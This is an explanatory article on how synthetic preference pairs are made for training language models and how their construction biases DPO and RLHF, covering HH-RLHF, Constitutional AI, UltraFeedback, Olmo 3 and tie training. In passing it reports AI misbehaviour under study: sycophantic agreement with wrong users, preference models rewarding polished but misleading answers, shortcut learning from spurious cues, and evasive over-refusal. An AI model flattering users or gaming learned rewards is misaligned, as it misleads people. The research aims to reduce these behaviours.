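# Synthetic preference data: how the way chosen and rejected responses are made shapes what a model learns

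## Preference pairs and the ways they are made

Synthetic preference data is training data for language models in which each item pairs a better response with a worse one. A model, or a person writing to specification, supplies the responses, the judgment of which is better, or both. Developers use this data late in training to shape a model's behavior, including how closely it follows instructions, how it handles dangerous requests, and how long its answers are.

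A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. SFT gives the model examples to imitate but none to avoid.

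A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). In an invented example, the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. The chosen response is "About six minutes, then straight into cold water." The rejected response is "Great question! Eggs are a wonderful source of protein. Boil yours for twelve minutes and enjoy!" Whoever made this pair presumably meant to teach accuracy, but the responses also differ in length, in the opening compliment and in the number of exclamation marks, and nothing in the pair shows that the cooking time is the difference that matters. A model trained on thousands of such pairs might learn to give more accurate answers, or just shorter ones without compliments. Most problems with synthetic preference data start from this ambiguity.

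### Two ways to train on a pair

The older method first trains a reward model, a second model that learns from preference pairs to score the quality of a response. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. The gap between two scores then predicts which response a person would pick. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call theirs a preference model, and they found its predictions very well calibrated when it was trained on helpfulness data alone. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the main model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training moves the main model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. When people judge the pairs, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning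 from human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, trains the main model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model. A DPO run generates no text, and the core of the loss fits in four lines of code. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert credits DPO with opening up preference training at a time when many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF.

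By using standard DPO instead of reinforcement learning, the developer gives up fresh data. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new responses and getting scores for them, so training can penalise bad habits as they appear, at least where the reward model gives them low scores. A standard DPO run uses only pairs collected beforehand. If the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs differ in the wrong respects, nothing later in the run corrects it.

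### Who writes the responses, and what sets the label

Making a preference pair means deciding where the responses come from and how to label one as better. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sort the common preference datasets by these two decisions, which also works well for synthetic data in general.

The generator of a response is the model or person that wrote it. The two responses in a pair may have the same generator or different ones. A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it. On-policy pairs contain good and bad text that the model already tends to produce, whereas another model's text may be unlike anything it would write. Lambert thinks that including some on-policy responses helps DPO work on the right region of possible text.

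The label can come from a person who reads both responses, from a judge (a language model prompted to pick the best of several responses), or from a reward model's scores. The developer can also label responses without comparing them, by deciding in advance that everything from one source counts as chosen. The table lists the main combinations.

| Route | Who writes the chosen response | Who writes the rejected response | What decides the label |
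|---|---|---|---|
| People choose between model samples | A model | The same model or another | A person's choice |
| People write or edit | A person, writing or correcting to a brief | A person writing a flawed answer on purpose, or whoever wrote the unedited version | The brief |
| Good-then-bad prompting | One model, told to answer well | The same model, told to answer badly | The instruction |
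| Revision | A model, rewriting a first answer | The model that gave the first answer | The order of the drafts |
| Stronger versus weaker | A more capable model | A less capable model | The models' general ranking |
| Ranking several candidates | Whichever generator's response scored best | The generator of a lower-scoring response, often the lowest | A judge or a reward model |

Good-then-bad prompting, revision and stronger-versus-weaker pairing label each pair by how its responses were produced, so nobody has to look at the pair first. This makes the pairs cheap to produce, but the labels can be wrong. A model told to answer badly sometimes answers rather well, and a second draft can be worse than the first.

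If every chosen response comes from one source and every rejected response from another, any habit that distinguishes the sources predicts the label, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. One example is a larger model's frequent use of bullet points. Ranking several candidates weakens this link, because the same generator can produce the chosen response for one prompt and the rejected response for the next, but the labels then reflect the judge's preferences.

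### From human choices to model-made pairs

Developers turned to synthetic pairs because human pairs are expensive and slow to collect, and because they have to collect more human pairs whenever they want a different behaviour from the model. For Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for helpful and harmless), for example, Bai and colleagues recruited workers through the online labour platforms MTurk and Upwork to chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker picked one of two candidate replies. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the picked reply in those pairs is the one to train against.

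The first round of HH-RLHF data collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds with improved models added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. People wrote the prompts and chose between two model-written responses, so the dataset is already partly synthetic.

The workers' choices were noisy, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The workers, who were not expected to check facts closely, often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. On a separate test set, the preference models were confidently wrong in only a few cases, and each time they favoured a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, an Anthropic researcher had written the misleading answer, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the preference model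 may have failed because it had trained only on text from models. So even when people did the labelling, the source of the responses seems to have affected what the preference model learned.

Later the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model's labels for harmlessness. The human input on harm shrank to 16 short written principles and a handful of worked examples. The method has two stages, which people often treat as one.

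In the first stage, a model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the revision calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The two answers would make a natural preference pair, as in the revision route in the table, but Constitutional AI used the revisions as SFT data instead.

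The preference pairs came from the second stage. The model that had trained on the revisions generated two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, more than three quarters of which were model-written. A separate model judged each pair by answering a multiple-choice question that contained a principle and the two responses. In the basic version, the labels were the probabilities the judge assigned to the two options, so they recorded how close each judgment was. The team trained a preference model on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning started from the model that had written the harmlessness responses, so those pairs were on-policy at the outset. Bai and colleagues suspected that this match helped, but did not test it.

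The clearest gain was more control over what the labels rewarded. Workers on the HH-RLHF project had tended to reward evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Fixing that with human labels would have required new instructions and new comparisons. With an AI judge, the developer edits a sentence and runs the labelling again. When some of the constitutional models turned out too accusatory, the team rewrote the principles to discourage that tone. The models seemed to improve, though the evidence came from reading samples, not from measurement. A person can also read and object to a list of 16 principles, which isn't possible with tens of thousands of separate choices.

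For academic and open-source groups, the problem was mostly money. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) observed in *UltraFeedback* that the preference datasets available to them were either small or limited to particular tasks. They counted 17,966 pairs from OASST1, which has human ratings, and 340,025 from UltraFeedback, which was rated entirely by GPT-4. They also expected AI feedback to improve as the models doing the rating improved, even if the method stayed the same.

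UltraFeedback uses 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each prompt, four models chosen at random each wrote one response, which allows up to six pairs per prompt. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. It read all four responses together, which was meant to keep the scoring consistent.

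Cui and colleagues also chose the pool of models deliberately. Models from the same family tend to write alike, so the pool included several sizes of the same family. The same style would then appear in both good and bad responses, and style alone would be a poor guide to the label. This was an early attempt to prevent such shortcuts through the choice of models that write the responses. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback was the first prominent open dataset of synthetic preferences and helped set off the wave of DPO work that followed.

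Intel's orca_dpo_pairs was labelled without a judge. According to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 supplied the chosen responses and LLaMA-13B, a much weaker open model, supplied the rejected ones. The labels are all correct only if the stronger model's response is always better. The data-tools company Argilla later checked all 12,859 pairs, using a version of GPT-4 as judge. *Clean an existing preference dataset* reports that the judge preferred the rejected response in about 2,000 pairs and scored about 4,000 as ties, so it upheld the original label in only a little over half of the pairs. Judges also make mistakes, but one might expect a GPT-4 judge to favour GPT-4's writing if anything, which would raise its agreement with the original labels.

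### The preference data of Olmo 3

Recent open pipelines combine several ways of making preference pairs. Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data in late 2025, is a well-documented example. Several other developers used DPO or closely related methods around the same time, including NVIDIA for Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI for LFM2. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks that DPO suits pipelines like this one, which learn from the output of many other models, and that most labs have the engineering resources to use methods that can achieve better results.

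Dolci Instruct DPO is the preference dataset for the chat version of Olmo 3. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists 259,922 prompts. About 28% concern general chat and precise instruction following, 16% code, 13% science, and roughly 10% each mathematics and safety. Another 22,303 prompts come straight from UltraFeedback. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which studies the dataset's side effects, breaks it down by construction: 125,000 stronger-versus-weaker pairs, 125,000 pairs labeled by a judge and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

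For the stronger-versus-weaker pairs, Qwen3-32B generated every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, which has roughly one-fiftieth as many parameters, generated every rejected one. No judge ranks the responses. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. The pairs are entirely off-policy because Qwen models wrote all the responses, while the model being trained was Olmo.

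The judged pairs are based on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1 judging responses from a pool of 23 open models. The Olmo team's first version used a better judge and newer generators than the older Olmo pipeline, but it did not improve on the older data. The team guessed that nearly all the generators had become good, leaving little difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. So they made sure that every set of candidates included responses from weaker models, and they used the worst response in each set as the rejected one. This fixed the problem, but it also made the judged pairs more like stronger-versus-weaker pairs, because capable models now supply many of the chosen responses and weak models are included to supply rejected ones.

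The dataset includes multi-turn pairs because people hold conversations with chat models, while most preference data stops after one exchange. For half of these pairs, a model extended a single prompt into a conversation by generating the user's follow-up requests. For the other half, the team added related questions or paraphrases of the prompt as earlier turns. The two sides of a pair differ only in the last reply, so it is clear which turn the label refers to. Those last replies again come from a stronger and a weaker model, either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen models. Together with the 125,000 delta-learning pairs, the multi-turn pairs make up a little over half of the dataset, and the labels for all of them depend only on which model wrote each response.

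In the Olmo team's pairs, the chosen response was usually longer than the rejected one, because larger models write longer answers and judges tend to like longer answers. It was longer by at least 538 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in a fifth of the judged pairs, and by at least 564 in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. Before training, the team therefore dropped chat and multi-turn pairs in which the two lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. They did not apply the filter to other subjects, such as code and mathematics, so the length gap remained there.

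## What the training objective takes from a pair

Developers need length filters like the Olmo team's because nothing in the DPO loss separates a difference in length from a difference in quality. The loss is one number per pair, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

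Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the natural logarithm of the fraction. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant $\beta$, which is often 0.1, keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. The reward margin is everything inside the outer brackets.

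At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training moves the chosen log-ratio to +5 and the rejected one to −15. With $\beta$ = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to 0.127. Log-ratios of −5 and −25 give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen response is then about 150 times less likely than it was before training.

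The loss ignores absolute probabilities because of how it is derived. Lambert starts from the goal of RLHF, in which $\beta$ scales the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best model for that goal gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, sets the probability that a person prefers one response to another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels and only the gap between the log-ratios remains.

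Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, on both. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. If the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. Pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore affect training the most, and pairs it has already separated widely have almost no effect.

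If both responses open with the same sentence, that sentence has the same probability in both and cancels out of the loss. All the differences remain, and the model can lower the loss by using any of them to tell the responses apart. In the egg example, it could use either the compliment or the cooking time.

### Why the chosen response can become less likely

In practice, both responses often lose probability, as in the second set of log-ratios above. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the probability of the chosen responses drifted down. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *3D-Properties*, which is named for three effects: the likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability disperses onto responses that appear in no pair.

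Their argument starts from how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each response's probability. The reaction to a change in the rejected probability is $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ times the reaction to the same change in the chosen one. If the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, this factor is ten, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Because the two responses answer the same prompt and usually share wording, lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. The pair does not determine which responses gain the lost probability.

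Yan and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability at first and later lost it, while two responses that appeared in none of the pairs gained probability. But they trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs (complete passes through the data), whereas a real DPO run often makes only one. The factor above also depends on measuring in raw probabilities. In log-probabilities the two pushes are equal, and Yan and colleagues report in their appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size on both sides. Shared wording is therefore the more convincing part of the explanation.

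Their experiments with real models are less alarming. They trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model, on four versions of a mathematics dataset, which differed in whether the chosen and rejected responses came from the model itself or from elsewhere. The chosen responses became less likely only in the fully on-policy version, and only slightly, with the average log-probability per token going from −0.3603 to −0.3629. That version also produced the best model, which earned full marks on 47.5% of test questions, against 44.5% before training and between 44.2% and 46.6% for the other three versions. In two of those three, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, which had a low likelihood under the model before training and so had much more room to rise. A falling chosen likelihood is therefore weak evidence that a run has gone wrong. Yan and colleagues put more weight on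 how fast the likelihood of the rejected responses falls, and it fell most slowly in the on-policy version.

Developers can counteract the fall by adding an SFT term to the loss, which keeps rewarding the chosen response however unlikely the rejected one becomes. They can also use a smaller $\beta$ on the rejected side. Yan and colleagues tried this smaller $\beta$ on 2,000 mathematics questions and raised the share with full marks from 29.9% to 30.1%, or about four more questions.

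### Intended and spurious features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve, called a log-linear model, to work out which differences a language model will use. The paper represents each response as a list of numerical features. Intended features (causal, in the paper's terms) determine how good the response is. The rest are spurious features, such as length or formality, which may correlate with the label in the training data but would not change anyone's preference if they varied on their own. The model multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results, and the probability of a response is proportional to $e$ raised to that total.

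For a log-linear model, the DPO loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\, \tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi)$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the list of feature differences, chosen minus rejected, and $\tilde\theta$ is how far training has moved each weight from its starting value. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no label. Intended and spurious features enter it in exactly the same way, so a weight on either kind lowers the loss if the feature helps to predict which response is chosen. At the first step, each weight moves in proportion to the average difference in its feature across the dataset.

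Suppose a dataset has two features that each differ by +1 or −1 in every pair. Accuracy, the intended feature, is higher in the chosen response in 90% of pairs, so its average difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other feature is a marker, perhaps a stock opening phrase or a leaked label, which is higher in the chosen response in every pair, so its average difference is 1. The initial gradients for accuracy and the marker are therefore in the ratio 0.8 to 1, a small advantage for the marker that grows. If the marker alone produced a margin of 4, the weight on every pair would fall from 0.5 to 0.018 and the gradient for accuracy would fall from 0.4 to 0.014, leaving the model little to gain from learning about accuracy.

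Without the marker, accuracy would end up contributing 2.20 to the margin, the logarithm of 9-to-1 odds. With the marker, it ends up contributing exactly half that, 1.10, while the marker's contribution keeps growing as long as training continues. The resulting model still prefers the accurate response when neither response has the marker, but it prefers the inaccurate one when the marker is on that response. The linear approximation that Moya and colleagues use for their theorems puts all the weight on the marker, but it is valid only while margins are small.

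A spurious feature can also gain weight even if it favours neither side on average. Suppose the chosen response is better by 3 points and one unit longer in half the pairs, and better by 1 point and one unit shorter in the other half. Length does not predict the label. But the model soon learns to separate the pairs with the wide quality gap, so they contribute less to the gradient. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the narrow-gap pairs, in which the chosen response is shorter, and under the linear approximation the model ends up penalising length as strongly as it rewards quality. Moya and colleagues call this correlation leakage. A developer who only checked that chosen and rejected responses had the same average length would miss it.

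More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Moya and colleagues split a model's error in use into a part caused by having too few examples and a part caused by the spurious weights. A larger dataset shrinks only the first part, because it gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights. When they trained small neural networks on up to 128,000 pairs, accuracy stayed at around 25% on test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Tests on similar data will not reveal this reliance on the spurious feature, because it does no harm while the feature still predicts quality. The analysis also covers reward models, since their loss has the same form.

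Real DPO runs often exceed the small margins the theorems assume, and real responses do not come with a list of intended and spurious features. The paper's language-model experiment gives some reason to think the account still applies. Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 choices between two hotels. Quality depended on attributes such as price, distance and star rating, but better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, which did not count towards quality. The trained model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data. Its accuracy was 74% when the irrelevant attributes were no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when better hotels had the worse irrelevant attributes.

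### Adding pairs that tie

The same paper's remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, and to choose the preferred response by coin flip. The loss function stays the same. Suppose a model relies on the marker enough to give it a margin of 2. On a tie, its loss is 0.127 if the response with the marker is labelled as chosen and 2.127 if the other one is, for an average of 1.127. A model that ignores the marker would have a loss of 0.693. Ties therefore penalise reliance on the marker without putting pressure on the intended feature, which is the same in both responses.

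If 30% of the pairs in the accuracy-and-marker dataset are made ties, the marker's weight no longer grows indefinitely. The marker's contribution settles at about 1.2, while accuracy's rises from 1.1 to about 1.5, so accuracy outweighs the marker when the two conflict.

With the same share of ties in the hotel data, accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 92%. It rose from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant attributes were uncorrelated with quality, and from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties produced about half of the total gain. The model did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation, which is a little odd. The ties may have overcorrected slightly, so that the model began to favour hotels with worse irrelevant attributes.

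*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, examines which ties to add. It shows that a model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two responses. The developer first trains a model on the ordinary pairs alone, then uses it to measure the reward margin on every available tie. The ties with the largest margins, in either direction, are those where the model most strongly prefers one of two equally good responses. The developer adds these to the data and trains a new model from the original starting point.

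The team tested this on a new version of the hotel task, choosing from a pool of 2,000 ties. With the correlation reversed, the model got 30.5% right without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 selected ties. The model trained with selected ties scored 92.9% when the attributes had no relation to quality, so here the ties seem to have removed the shortcut without reversing it. A second task used real responses to safety-related prompts. The safe response was always the better one, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that it usually had more of them. With the emoji cue reversed, the model scored 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. The model trained with selected ties scored 81.3% when the emojis carried no information, so it still used them to some extent.

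Ties can also lower accuracy on ordinary data. When Moya and colleagues added all 2,000 ties to the emoji task, accuracy on pairs like the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, though there was no such drop on the hotel task. On the hotel task with all 2,000 ties, training a new model worked better than continuing to train the flawed one. With the correlation reversed, the new model reached 95.3% accuracy and the other reached 80.2%.

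Making ties is the harder problem. In both language-model experiments, the researchers knew which feature was spurious because they had added it. Someone with an ordinary synthetic dataset could make ties for features that are likely to be spurious, such as length or formatting, by rewriting a response without changing its content. For unknown features, one proposal is to pair two responses written for other prompts, on the grounds that neither answers the current one. Such responses usually differ in content too, so the theory behind tie training does not cover them.

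### SFT, DPO and KTO on the same flawed data

Since DPO learns from differences, one might expect it to be more vulnerable to spurious cues than SFT, which only copies the chosen responses. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025). They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets with deliberate flaws, and compared SFT, DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that maximises a model of human utility instead of the likelihood of the recorded preferences. Each dataset had two versions, one with the flaw in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%.

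The table shows accuracy on broader test data, averaged over the three models, for seven of the nine datasets. The first figure in each cell is for the 10% version and the second for the 90% version.

| Task and flaw in the chosen responses | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Questions about a document: answer always in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
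| Questions about a document: always contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: always contain a certain keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Arithmetic: result always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Arithmetic: always contain a certain common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Following instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

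On the other two datasets, which also concerned following instructions, accuracy was close to zero for SFT and KTO and at most 13% for DPO.

DPO was the most robust method where the flaw did the most damage. When 90% of the chosen answers were "no answer", SFT lost more than three quarters of its accuracy and KTO about a third, while DPO lost less than a tenth. DPO's performance also barely changed when the answers always came from the later part of the document. In arithmetic, DPO and KTO did much better than SFT in both versions. But SFT did better on most of the document questions, and Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is the most robust for every task.

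The comparison is weaker evidence about the three losses than it seems. Most of the gaps between methods were already there when only 10% of the data was flawed, and the methods were not compared on clean data. SFT also went through the data three times, at nearly seven times the learning rate of DPO, which went through it once. DPO's scores on the document questions stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the flaw, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the models, so some of its apparent robustness may come from gentler training.

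The tests also measured only whether answers were correct. A model that learned to add an unnecessary date to every correct answer would have kept its full score, so the flat results for dates and keywords do not show that the models ignored those cues.

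## Pairs written or edited to order

Shuieh and colleagues put the flaws into their datasets on purpose. Similar flaws appear by accident when a person or a model tries to write a good response and a bad one, because a writer who knows the label in advance tends to write differently for each label.

### What people's habits give away

Writing pairs by hand is slow. At ten minutes a pair, one person writes about 50 a day, so 5,000 pairs take about 100 working days. In a dataset that small, the habits of a few writers can affect a large share of the pairs. Writers also reuse templates, and their deliberately bad answers can be so bad that the model learns little from them. In DPO, the model soon separates an absurd answer from a sensible one, and the pair then has almost no effect on training. Making an absurd answer less likely also helps little if the model would never have given it.

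The best measurements of writers' habits come from natural language inference, an older task in which a model classifies how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. Given the premise, the hypothesis is either definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 examples. Crowd workers were shown a photo caption and wrote three new sentences, one for each label. They therefore knew the label before they wrote, just like someone writing a chosen and a rejected response.

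Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Workers often made true sentences by generalising, so "animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment. For neutral sentences they added a purpose or an adjective, which also made the sentences longer. For false ones they used "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since a sleeping person can't be doing what the photo shows. "Cat" also suggested contradiction, probably because many of the photos were of dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose worked example described two dogs running through a field as animals outdoors.

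Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, but templates can leave clues too. On one dataset generated by software from templates, the classifier scored 86.6%, while always guessing the most common label would score 65.4%.

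On another generated dataset, the classifier scored 49.95%, no better than guessing. Each hypothesis copied the premise but replaced a pronoun with a noun. "People raise dogs because they are obedient" gives a true hypothesis if "dogs" replaces "they" and a false one if "people" does. The true and false versions differed only in that noun. The dataset's small size, only 3,400 examples, may also have held the classifier back.

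Replacing the crowd workers with language models makes the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting data, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI. Ten words were enough to score above 60%. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples, mostly to contradict whatever the people in the photo were doing. The researchers still agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 92.7% for SNLI, so checking label accuracy would have missed the problem.

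Researchers responded partly by changing the tests. Gururangan and colleagues released "hard" test sets containing only the examples their classifier got wrong. One leading model scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test and 72.7% on the hard part. Later papers, such as *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), used these sets to check whether a model relied on clues in the hypothesis. Others, from *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) to *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), changed the training method to reduce the effect of the clues. Most developers of model-written datasets now add automatic filters or human checks, according to Proebsting and Poliak, though some release the text unfiltered.

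Filtering can create new clues. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word starts to predict the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### A template against sycophancy

Templates can also work in the developer's favour, because they make it easy to balance a feature exactly. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used one to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They produced SFT data in five steps:

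1. Take a labelled example from one of 17 public datasets, such as the text "this movie is great" with the label "positive sentiment".
2. Turn it into a true claim (the text is positive sentiment) or a false one (the text is not positive sentiment), at random.
3. Invent a user with a random name, age and university, who agrees or disagrees with the claim, also at random.
4. Ask the model whether it agrees with the claim, and list the two possible answers in random order.
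5. Set the correct answer according to the claim, ignoring the user's opinion.

The user is right in about half of the examples, so a model can't do better than chance by copying the user's opinion.

This works only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. Otherwise the correct answers look random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 examples with the opinions removed. They dropped every example that the model got wrong, so each model had its own training set. They then mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps.

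On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the trained models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The other test used absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The original models, apart from the smallest, rejected these almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to agree. After training, the larger models rejected them almost every time in both cases. One 62-billion-parameter model was close to perfect when trained with the filter but behaved erratically without it.

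The 8-billion-parameter model ended up agreeing with the false sums. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to judge the claims and that the filter therefore kept only its lucky guesses. The template could also explain the result. Every true claim says that the text "is" something and every false claim says that it "is not", so a model could get all the training examples right by checking for "is not". The false sums don't contain those words, so a model relying on this clue would agree with all of them. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

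The sums were also all false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them as true, even without a user's opinion. Sycophancy decreased most on tests worded like the training template, and some of it gradually returned when training continued past 1,000 steps.

The balancing and the filter also apply to preference pairs. Suppose a developer writes only pairs in which the user is wrong, the rejected response agrees and the chosen response disagrees. Disagreement then predicts the label perfectly, and DPO can produce a model that contradicts users even when they are right. To prevent this, the developer needs about as many pairs in which the user is right and the chosen response agrees. The filter matters because a model that can't tell which response is correct can only learn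 from other differences, such as length or tone.

### Opposite instructions for the two sides

A model can also write both responses freely, without a template. In *RLCD*, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each prompt twice, for example once with an added phrase asking for a harmless response and once with a phrase asking for a harmful one. The first answer automatically became the chosen response. They advise wording the two instructions as similarly as possible, so that the responses differ mainly in the intended quality. Their instructions for harmlessness and helpfulness were a few words in parentheses.

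They compared this with AI feedback in the style of Constitutional AI, in which the model judges two of its own answers to the same prompt. Two such answers are often about equally good, so a weak judge picks almost at random. When LLaMA-7B produced the data, a preference model trained on the judged pairs agreed with human choices about harmlessness only 35.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Training on pairs made with opposite instructions raised this to 52.4%. On helpfulness, agreement was 60.6% with the judged pairs and 64.4% with opposite instructions.

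The advantage shrank when a larger model produced the data. Yang and colleagues also had the model judge and relabel the pairs it had written under opposite instructions, then used GPT-4 to compare the final models trained on each set of labels. With LLaMA-7B producing the data, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With LLaMA-30B, this fell to 54.6%, and GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the new labels in 63.6% of story-outline comparisons. The instructions therefore labelled pairs better than a weak judge did, but not clearly better than a stronger one. Today's models are much more capable than LLaMA-30B, so checking the labels afterwards is probably worthwhile. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds a scoring step to do this because opposite instructions don't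 guarantee that the intended response is better.

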